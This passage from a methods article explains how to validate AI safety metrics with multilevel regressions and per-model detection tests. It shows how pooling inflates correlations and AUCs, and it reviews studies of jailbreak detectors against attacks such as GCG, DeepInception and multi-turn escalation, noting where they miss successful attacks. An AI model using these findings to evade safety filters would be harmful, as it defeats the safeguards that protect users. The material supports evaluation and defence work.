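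Some researchers keep the uncentred score and add the group's average as an extra term. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses this form. The slope between groups is the sum of the two coefficients, so the coefficient on the average is only the slope between groups minus the slope within groups. It is zero whenever one score point predicts the same difference in the outcome at both levels, even for a metric that ranks models very well.

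### A pooled correlation across fifteen languages

Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, tested whether statistics of a model's hidden states could show which questions are worth passing from a small model to a larger one. The study used 9,000 questions in 15 African languages about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each question, Ogunade measured how much the probability of the right answer rose with the larger model and correlated this gain with the statistics.

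| Statistic of the hidden states | Share of its variance between languages | Pooled correlation with the gain | Correlation within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion (how much their directions differ) | 76% | 0.296 | 0.061 |
| Effective rank (how many dimensions they occupy) | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |

Pooling made the correlation for angular dispersion almost five times as large and hid the one for effective rank. Someone who chose between the statistics by their pooled correlations would have kept angular dispersion, although effective rank has the stronger relationship within languages.

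Ogunade expected that the more a statistic varies between languages, the more pooling would distort its correlation. This held strongly for hidden states from one model (a correlation of 0.92) but hardly at all for those from two others (0.13 each). This may be because, in the formula for the pooled correlation, the distortion also depends on how much of the gain's variation is between languages and on how closely the language averages of the statistic and the gain agree.

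The correlation of −0.127 is extremely unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻³²), but it had little practical use. In the 11 languages where the small model beat guessing, Ogunade used hidden states and the small model's confidence to choose which 60% of questions to send to the larger model. The combined system answered 54.5% correctly, compared with 57.7% for the larger model alone. Perfect choices would have given 68.8%. With thousands of prompts, a safety metric's β_W can also be highly significant but too small to be useful.

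### Turning coefficients into harm rates

Suppose a metric has a β_B of 2.0 per standard deviation of the models' average scores and a β_W of 0.1 per standard deviation of the prompt scores within a model. Adding a coefficient to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e raised to that coefficient.

| Invented fit | Coefficient | Odds of harm multiplied by | Harm rate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
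| One standard deviation up between models | 2.0 | 7.4 | 28% |
| One standard deviation up within a model | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.5% |

This metric would help a buyer avoid a dangerous model, but it would be almost useless to a red-teamer sorting one model's prompts. Even a prompt two standard deviations above the model's average has a predicted harm rate of only 6%.

The coefficients are closer together when both are expressed per score point. If the standard deviation is 10 points between models and 5 points within them, the coefficients per point are 0.20 and 0.02, so the between-model coefficient is ten times the within-model coefficient instead of twenty times. Coefficients per standard deviation show how much the metric separates the models or prompts in the test. An analyst has to compare the coefficients per point to find out whether a score point means the same at both levels.

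The harm rates in the table also apply to a typical prompt, one whose random terms are zero. When harm is rare, a model's average harm rate across prompts is usually higher than its typical rate, because a few very dangerous prompts raise the average. If the prompts varied as much as in the red-team regression above, with a standard deviation of 1.92, the typical rates of 5% and 28% would correspond to average rates of about 13% and 36%. Comparing the regression's predictions with observed harm rates therefore requires averaging the predicted probabilities over the random terms.

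### Prompts that score high everywhere

A score can be well above its model's average because the metric scores that prompt high in every model, or because it scores the prompt unusually high in this one. When every model has answered every prompt, the regression can separate these two causes by using the prompt's average score over all models. In the first invented table, prompt 2 scored 44 in Model B, 1.67 below the overall average of 45.67.

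| Part of the score | Value for Model B, prompt 2 | Meaning of a positive coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average minus overall average | −0.67 | Models that score high produce more harm |
| Prompt's average over all models minus overall average | +0.67 | Prompts that score high everywhere are more dangerous in general |
| What remains | −1.67 | The metric finds prompts on which a particular model is unusually weak |

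Model B was especially weak on Prompt 2. The metric scored this prompt slightly above average across all three models, but it scored B's response lower than the prompt and model averages predict. The difference between B's score and that prediction therefore had the wrong sign.

The shared coefficient matters most to someone who wants to reuse one list of prompts on many models, while the coefficient on the remainder matters to someone who has to find weaknesses specific to one model. If a metric reads only the prompt, its remainder is always zero, so any success it has within a model comes from the shared part.

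A β_W near zero can also result from two coefficients that cancel. Suppose the two parts of the deviation have equal variance, with coefficients of 0.10 per point for the shared part and −0.06 for the remainder. The combined β_W would be about 0.02 per point, as in the invented fit. The metric would still help find generally dangerous prompts, but it would mislead a red-teamer about what makes one model different.

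If the metric scores completions, the equation needs one more term, equal to the completion's score minus the average score for that model and prompt. Its coefficient measures whether the metric distinguishes harmful from harmless completions of the same prompt.

### A slope for each model

The equation so far uses the same β_W for every model. Replacing it with β_W + b_m, where b_m is another random term, lets the metric work better in some models than in others. If the average slope is 0.1 and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope is negative in about 42% of models. In those models, the metric tends to give higher scores to safer prompts.

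*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) reports differences of this kind. The researchers gave 11 models questionnaires and tested their behaviour on four tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking. They repeated this under about 54 combinations of settings per model to check whether each model's answers and behaviour changed together. For a questionnaire about the specific behaviour in each task, the within-model correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.25. It was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so applying the average to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would predict the wrong direction.

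They also fitted a regression with centred scores and separate within-model and between-model coefficients. For a standard personality questionnaire, all eight within-model coefficients were between −0.05 and 0.05. But models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks on average, with a between-model coefficient of 0.63. The invented fit had the same pattern. However, this regression covered only 11 models, and another between-model coefficient was −0.96, strongly against what personality theory predicts.

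β_W is also easy to misread in their data. On three of the four tasks, the centred points formed two clusters, one for each of two policies that the questionnaire described. The correlation within models therefore came mostly from the difference between policies, not from a steady relationship under either one. Plain requests and jailbreaks could form similar clusters in a safety test. A metric that only distinguished jailbreaks from plain requests would then have a large β_W but couldn't predict which jailbreaks work. Adding a term for the type of attack to the regression would reveal this.

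When slopes vary by model, the regression pulls the uncertain slopes of models with few harmful completions towards the average of the other models. This effect, called shrinkage, usually improves the estimates overall, but the slope for a very safe model may then mainly reflect how well the metric works on other models.

### How medicine tests substitute outcomes

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they replace a slow outcome, such as death, with a faster one, such as tumour growth. They call the replacement a surrogate and test it at two levels. At the patient level, they check whether people with better surrogate results live longer. At the trial level, they check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also extend life more. In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues published a widely used method that fits a multilevel regression to many trials and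 reports a squared correlation for each level.

A surrogate that predicts patients' outcomes may not predict a treatment's effect on those outcomes. Patients with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its results in 1989 and 1991, two drugs that suppressed these heartbeats more than doubled the death rate.

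A medical test across trials compares the effects of treatments, each measured against a control group, whereas β_B compares models that may differ in many ways besides their safety training. A developer who wants to use a metric to choose between kinds of safety training needs something closer to the medical test. That would mean applying several kinds to the same starting models and checking whether those that lower the metric's score most also lower the harm rate most.

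### What current guidance offers

Recent guidance recommends multilevel regressions for testing AI but uses them mainly to estimate how well models perform. For example, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), analyses 22 models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of that kind). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The report's regressions rely on more assumptions than simpler methods but gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy.

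The same distinction applies to a safety metric, where a tester has to decide whether β_W should describe the 600 prompts in the test or future prompts like them. Testers usually care about future prompts, in which case the margin of error has to include the uncertainty from testing on only a sample of prompts.

The regressions also show how much of the variation is between questions and how much is between repeated answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. For word problems about tables, the results varied more between questions, while for questions about logical fallacies they varied more between repeated answers.

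*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such regressions, also called HiBayES. The framework is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability distribution for every unknown quantity and updates it using the data. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, but the regression's overall estimate lies midway between the scores for the two types. A safety test with far more prompts of one type than another needs similar care.

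*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, compares four ways to calculate uncertainty: simple confidence intervals, resampling single items, resampling whole groups of items, and Bayesian multilevel regression. The first two ignored the groups and gave biased estimates that could suggest false differences between models. Resampling whole groups accounted for the groups, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. In a test of AI agents, the regression's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

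None of these regressions, as described, includes the score of a metric under test. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* offers the closest guidance. It adds terms for the judge, for example to measure how much a grade changes when a language model gives it instead of a person. To validate a safety metric with the same software, a tester has to add the model's average score and the centred prompt score to the equation.

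### Too few models

The number of models limits the precision of β_B, just as it does for a between-model correlation. Suppose β_B is 2.0 and the models' harm rates vary around the metric's predictions with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. With eight models, the 95% interval for β_B is about 1.1 to 2.9, even if the tester knows every harm rate exactly. One step up in the metric could then raise a 5% harm rate to anywhere from 13% to 50%. With 36 independent models, the range is 22% to 35%.

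Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in rankings of models as agents. Each of nine benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the best model often depended on the scaffold. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the rankings by at most 0.10, and on one benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Having few models also makes β_W uncertain if the slope varies between models. Suppose eight models each answer 600 prompts ten times, with an average slope of 0.1 and a harm rate of 5%. A regression that assumed one common slope and independent completions would give an interval of 0.06 to 0.14, which looks like firm evidence of a small benefit. But if the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval for the average slope is about −0.3 to 0.5.

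The same mistake can happen when resampling. Ogunade estimated the difference in accuracy between two models by resampling individual questions and got an interval of 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The interval widened to −3.5 to 8.3 when Ogunade resampled whole languages first. Someone who resamples data to find the uncertainty of β_B should likewise draw whole models.

### The wrong link

A straight-line regression on labels of 0 and 1 can make a metric appear to work better in dangerous models. If the slope within every model is 1.0 in log-odds, a one-unit increase in the metric raises the harm rate from 1% to 2.7% in a safe model and from 30% to 54% in a dangerous one. A straight-line regression would find slopes of about 2 and 24 percentage points, although the odds of harm rise by the same factor in both models.

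Mandujano Reyes found that linear regressions agreed well with a rank-based test, but advises checking this each time. The six models compared were all between 24% and 29% accurate, a range over which the log-odds curve is nearly straight. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that linear regression will work for safety data, where harm rates may range from below 1% to above 50%.

### Unstable fits

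Software can report a result without having estimated all the terms properly. In an early version of a simulation, Mandujano Reyes created data with weakly related groups of questions, and the regression estimated the variation between groups as exactly zero. This reduced it, without warning, to an ordinary regression that ignored the groups. A standard deviation of zero for u_m or for the varying slopes may mean that there are too few data to estimate it, so the tester should not conclude that all models behave alike.

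Log-odds are also hard to estimate for very safe models. If a model produces no harmful completions, the log-odds that best fit its own data are minus infinity. The random term keeps the estimate finite by pulling it towards those of the other models, but the result then depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. Hardy and colleagues used Bayesian priors partly because estimates of variation become unstable when nearly all results are successes or nearly all are failures.

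The bell curve may also describe the prompts poorly. On GAIA, a benchmark for agents, Luettgau and colleagues found that models usually solved a task on every attempt or on none. A beta-binomial regression, which draws a separate success rate for each task, fitted these results better than a regression that did not. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that the beta-binomial also fitted much better on two other benchmarks, where repeated results varied more than chance predicts. In a safety test, the pairing term w_mp absorbs some of this extra variation. If many prompts either always or never break a model, the tester should fit both kinds of regression and check whether β_W changes.

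For Bayesian fits, Luettgau and colleagues recommend running the calculation in four chains that start independently. The chains should agree, as measured by a statistic called R̂ that should be close to 1, and the software should report few or no divergences, which are steps where the calculation has failed. These checks can show that the software has solved the equation reliably, but they don't show whether the score was centred.

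## Testing the metric as a detector inside one model

A metric can have a clearly positive coefficient within models and still make a poor filter. A tester has to run it as a detector on each model separately to find out how many harmful completions it would catch and how many harmless ones it would block.

1. Label a sample of the model's completions, and split them by prompt into a calibration set and a test set.
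2. Compute the AUC on the test set.
3. Decide what false positive rate the operator can tolerate, and set the threshold on the calibration set. For a rate of 5% with 1,000 harmless completions, the threshold is the score that 50 of them exceed.
4. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to the test set, and record the recall and the false positive rate that it actually produces.
5. Use Bayes' rule to restate the precision at the harm rate expected in use.
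6. Repeat this for every model, and report the spread and the worst result as well as the average.

With few harmful completions, a model's result can be the worst through bad luck alone, so each result needs a confidence interval.

### How pooling inflates AUC

Suppose Model A produces 50 harmful completions in 1,000 and Model B produces 400 in 1,000. The metric gives every completion from A a score of 0.2 and every completion from B a score of 0.8. Within each model all the scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5. Pooling the 2,000 completions gives 450 harmful and 1,550 harmless ones, which form 697,500 harmful-harmless pairs.

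| Invented data | Pairs | Does the harmful completion score higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 47,500 | Tie |
| Both from B | 240,000 | Tie |
| Harmful from B, harmless from A | 380,000 | Always |
| Harmful from A, harmless from B | 30,000 | Never |

With each tie counted as half, the pooled AUC is (380,000 + 143,750)/697,500, or 0.75. The metric gives every completion from the same model the same score, yet many readers would take this AUC as evidence of a useful detector.

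Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for this split:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUC between groups,

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same group. Here λ is 0.41 and the AUC between groups is 0.93, so the formula gives 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.93 = 0.75. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on bias in medical prediction, splits the part between groups further, with one AUC for each direction. In the example these are 1 and 0, and the first dominates because it covers far more pairs.

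The pooled AUC also depends on which models are in the test. If a safer model with 5 harmful completions in 1,000 replaced A and the scores stayed the same, the pooled AUC would rise to 0.81.

Pooling can also hide a good detector. Suppose A's harmless completions score 0.7 and its harmful ones 0.9, while B's score 0.1 and 0.3. The AUC is 1 inside each model, but the pooled AUC is 0.46 because most of the pairs compare a harmful completion from B, at 0.3, with a harmless one from A, at 0.7.

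Which AUC to report depends on how people will use the ranking. According to *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), the pooled AUC is appropriate when a single ranking covers items from several groups, and an average of the separate AUCs when people use the rankings only within each group. Someone running a filter on one model needs the AUC for that model.

### One threshold for several models

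With constant scores of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, a threshold of 0.5 flags all of B's completions and none of A's. It would catch nothing for an operator running A and block every response for an operator running B. The pooled results still make it look like a crude but helpful filter, with a recall of 89% (400 of 450) and a false positive rate of 39% (600 of 1,550).

Even a metric that perfectly separates harmful from harmless completions within each model can fail in this way. If A's harmless completions score 0.1 and its harmful ones 0.3, and B's score 0.7 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 again flags everything from B and nothing from A. Thresholds of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B would make no mistakes. But separate thresholds help only if the metric puts each model's completions in roughly the right order. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that moving the threshold could not fix its automatic judges,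 because they performed close to chance at every threshold.

The calibration data also have to resemble the data the filter will be used on. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals to identify jailbreaks. These detectors score prompts, not completions, but they also need a threshold. The researchers set each threshold on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. On those prompts, the false positive rate for one detector, MTK, was 12% on Llama 3, 24% on Llama 2, 25% on Vicuna and 27% on Mistral.

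Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled the false positive rate better. It also revealed types of attack on which a detector had a high AUC but low recall. For example, if every harmful item scores above 90% of the harmless ones but below the other 10%, the AUC is 0.90, but a threshold with a 5% false positive rate catches none of the harmful items. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall for each type of attack at a stated low false positive rate, and treating AUC as supplementary.

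### Reporting the spread

Medical researchers have the same problem when many hospitals use one risk score. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (2014), van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues studied a score that predicts death after a brain injury, using 2,081 patients in 35 European centres. They used a version of AUC for survival times to measure how well the score ranked patients by risk. They argue that the values within centres matter most, because doctors decide whom to treat within a single centre.

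The overall value was 0.80, but the middle half of the centres ranged from 0.70 to 0.81. The average was 0.75 when every centre counted equally and 0.84 when more precise estimates counted more, because a few centres then dominated. Allowing for real differences between centres gave an average of 0.77 and a 95% range of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new centre.

An operator about to use a safety metric on a new model needs the range of values likely for that model. A confidence interval for the average across models would be much narrower, but it doesn't describe any particular model. In the hospital study, the estimated standard deviation of the centres' true values was √0.0072, or about 0.085, and adding patients at each centre would not reduce it.

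### A signal from output probabilities

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (May 2026) tests a signal based on the raw scores that a language model gives every possible next token at each step of a response. The signal is the average score of tokens that suggest compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", minus the average score of tokens that suggest refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". It doesn't require access to the model's hidden states.

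Four models each responded to 60 harmful requests under three attacks, which makes 720 completions in 12 conditions. The attacks were a conversation that gradually leads up to the request (MCM), a computer-optimized string of characters (GCG), and a template called DeepInception. Llama Guard 3, an automatic judge, labelled 285 completions as successful jailbreaks.

Averaged over the whole response, the signal was positive in 263 of the 285 successes and in 216 of the 435 failures. A filter that flagged every positive signal would therefore have a recall of 92%, a false positive rate of 50% and a precision of 55%. At a harm rate of 1%, the same error rates would give 92 correct flags and about 4,900 false ones in 10,000 completions, a precision of about 2%. The false positive rate could also change, because all 435 failures are responses to harmful requests, while ordinary traffic is mostly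 answers to innocent ones. (The paper does not propose the sign of the average as a filter.)

These totals pool all 12 conditions, which differ widely:

| Model and attack | Successes (of 60) | Successes with a positive signal | AUC, average signal | AUC, crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MCM | 3 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Llama, GCG | 5 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Llama, DeepInception | 33 | 30 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
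| Mistral, MCM | 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Mistral, GCG | 34 | 31 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mistral, DeepInception | 48 | 48 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Qwen, MCM | 24 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, GCG | 46 | 42 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Qwen, DeepInception | 35 | 35 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemma, MCM | 11 | 11 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, GCG | 20 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Gemma, DeepInception | 23 | 23 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

On Mistral with DeepInception, the signal was positive in all 48 successes, but the AUC is only 0.52, so the signal must also have been positive in at least 6 of the 12 failures. On Qwen with MCM, a filter based on the signal's sign would miss half the successes. Three of the four highest AUCs for the average signal come from conditions with five or fewer successes, so those three are very imprecise.

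The last column is for crossing time, the first step at which the signal turns negative. Pooled over all completions, crossing time had the highest AUC of the six simple measures, at 0.784, against 0.758 for the average signal. When AUC was computed separately for each condition and the conditions were weighted equally, the average signal was the best of the six at 0.750 and crossing time was the worst at 0.679. Pooling reversed the order of the two measures because it inflated crossing time's AUC by 0.105 and changed the average signal's by only 0.008.

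Even the separate AUCs may overstate how well the metric would work in practice. For each condition, the paper uses whichever direction better separates successes from failures, so no AUC can fall below 0.5. An operator has to choose the direction in advance and would do worse wherever that choice was wrong. The results also depend on the judge. The pooled AUC for crossing time is 0.734 with HarmBench's judge and 0.804 with GPT-4o. A classifier that combined 13 features of the signal reached 0.826 with the original judge.

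The researchers also tested the signal as a live filter that stops a response and substitutes a refusal unless the signal turns negative within the first five tokens. The filter cut the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% and stopped no responses to plain harmless requests. But it stopped 46% of responses to harmless requests put into the attacks' formats.

To reduce these false alarms, the researchers also required the signal before the first token to be below 6.3. They used this threshold for all four models, even though starting signals differ between models. On Mistral, the average starting signal was below 6.3 in every condition, so the new requirement changed almost nothing, and false alarms fell only from 45.6% to 44.4%. On Qwen, the average was above 6.3 in every condition. False alarms there fell from 47.8% to zero, but attack success dropped by only 16.1 percentage points, compared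 with 40.6 without the requirement.

### Which harmless items to include

A detector may be able to tell harmful requests from innocent ones but not successful attacks from failed ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a score computed from the internal attention of Llama 3.1 8B before the model writes anything. The score separated plain harmful requests from innocent ones with an AUC of 0.936. When the researchers put both kinds of request into jailbreaks, the AUC was still 0.803.

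Of the 100 harmful requests in jailbreaks, 27 produced harmful completions. The metric's AUC for distinguishing those 27 from the 73 that failed was 0.220, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Luo and colleagues then set a threshold that flagged 5.7% of innocent requests. It blocked 31 of the failed attacks but only 4 of the successful ones. Recall was therefore 35% if every attack counts as harmful, but 15% for the attacks that produced harmful completions.

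The filter still blocked successful attacks 2.6 times as often as innocent requests, but most of the requests it blocked were attacks that the model would have refused anyway. The model's internal signals did contain information about which attacks would succeed. A classifier trained on those signals to identify successful attacks, instead of harmful requests, reached an AUC of 0.930 on held-out requests.

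### Completions of the same prompt

Inside a single model, pooling over prompts can inflate the AUC, much as it inflated the correlation for Landesberg's judge. Bulut found an extreme case with a probe, a small classifier that used one model's hidden states after the first four tokens of each attempt at a math problem to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUC was 0.849 over 1,024 attempts at 128 problems. Within each of 22 problems that had 256 attempts and enough failures to study, its AUC averaged 0.496, which is about chance. The probe had detected which problems were hard but could not tell which attempts at the same problem would fail. Scoring each attempt only by how often the model's other attempts at that problem had succeeded, without reading the attempt itself, gave an AUC of 0.981 on the same 1,024 attempts.

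Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, avoid this by comparing only responses to the same prompt. For each harmful prompt they collected four harmful responses and eight harmless ones:

- three safe responses: a refusal, a warning and a suggestion of something legal instead
- three irrelevant responses, which are harmful answers to other prompts
- two useless responses: a repetition of the prompt and an empty affirmation such as "Sure, here is a guide" with no guide after it

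A metric gets half a point for a prompt if its lowest score for a harmful response is above its highest score for a safe one. It gets another half point if the lowest harmful score is also above the scores of all irrelevant and useless responses, or a quarter point if it ties with the highest of those scores. A metric that scores only the prompt would get zero, and random scores would get about 0.015 on average.

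| Metric | Overall score | Harmful above refusals | Harmful above irrelevant responses | Harmful above empty affirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' own classifier | 0.896 | 0.934 | 0.909 | 0.967 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.976 |
| METEOR | 0.765 | 0.993 | 0.723 | 0.938 |
| GPT-4o with StrongReject's instructions | 0.750 | 0.945 | 0.864 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o with JailbreakBench's instructions | 0.730 | 0.984 | 0.793 | 0.506 |
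| Llama Guard | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.204 |

ROUGE-1 and METEOR, which compare a response's words with those of a stored harmful answer, beat every existing language-model judge. The judges lost most of their points on empty affirmations. GPT-4o, using JailbreakBench's instructions, gave these an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1, although it was instructed to treat them as harmless. Word matching gives an empty affirmation a low score because it shares few words with a full answer.

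ROUGE-1 still isn't a good filter, because it needs a harmful answer to the same prompt for comparison, and an operator won't have one for a new request. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier that works without this comparison, using 300 examples, 200 of them labelled using ROUGE-1 scores.

The overall score is also much stricter than recall. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier catches 80% of harmful responses and never raises a false alarm. If its misses are independent, it catches all four harmful responses for only 41% of prompts (0.8⁴), so its overall score is 0.41. Llama Guard's score of 0.112 therefore doesn't mean it misses nine tenths of harmful responses.

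HarmMetric Eval compares responses to the same prompt, but the responses come from different models. Two of the four harmful responses come from models without safety training and two from jailbroken models, while the safe ones were generated by separately requesting a refusal, a warning and an alternative. A metric could score higher by detecting differences in style between these sources. A test of one operator's filter would make the same comparison among repeated completions to the same prompt from that operator's own model.

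### Four successes in thirty prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tested a metric inside one model, Llama 2 7B. They paired 30 attack prompts with innocent ones and built an attribution graph for each prompt, which maps which of the model's internal features influence which others as it processes the prompt. Their metric, path rerouting, measures how far the strongest paths in the innocent prompt's graph change under attack.

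Only four of the attacks succeeded. Path rerouting had a correlation of 0.461 with success (95% interval 0.19 to 0.72, p = 0.010). It was the best of four metrics, and a simple correction for trying four raises the p-value to 0.04.

Wagle and colleagues then looked at the 11 attacks that move from an innocent topic to a harmful one, for example from cooking to chemistry to explosives. This group included all four successful attacks, which had rerouting values of 0.88 or more. The seven failures had values of 0.67 or less, so a threshold of 0.8 classifies all 11 correctly. A random score would separate them this well only once in 330 tries, but that figure applies only if the metric and the group were chosen in advance. The researchers had already seen which attacks succeeded, and they moved one success into the group because it resembled the others.

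Even if they had fixed everything beforehand, perfect results on so few cases would leave wide margins of error. With four successes out of four, the 95% interval for recall starts at 40%. With no false alarms in seven failures, the interval for the false positive rate extends to 41%. If the false positive rate were that high, precision at a 1% harm rate would be about 2% even with perfect recall.

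The researchers also ran the method on 500 more pairs, in which 42 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting was exactly zero for every pair, so its AUC is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.8 would have missed all 42 successes. The innocent and harmful prompts in these pairs were about unrelated topics, such as polar bears and hacking, so their graphs had almost no features in common and no shared paths to compare. Wagle and colleagues describe this as a limit on where the metric applies, not as evidence about how jailbreaks work. It is also a serious obstacle to using the metric as a filter, because a real attack doesn't come with a matching innocent prompt.
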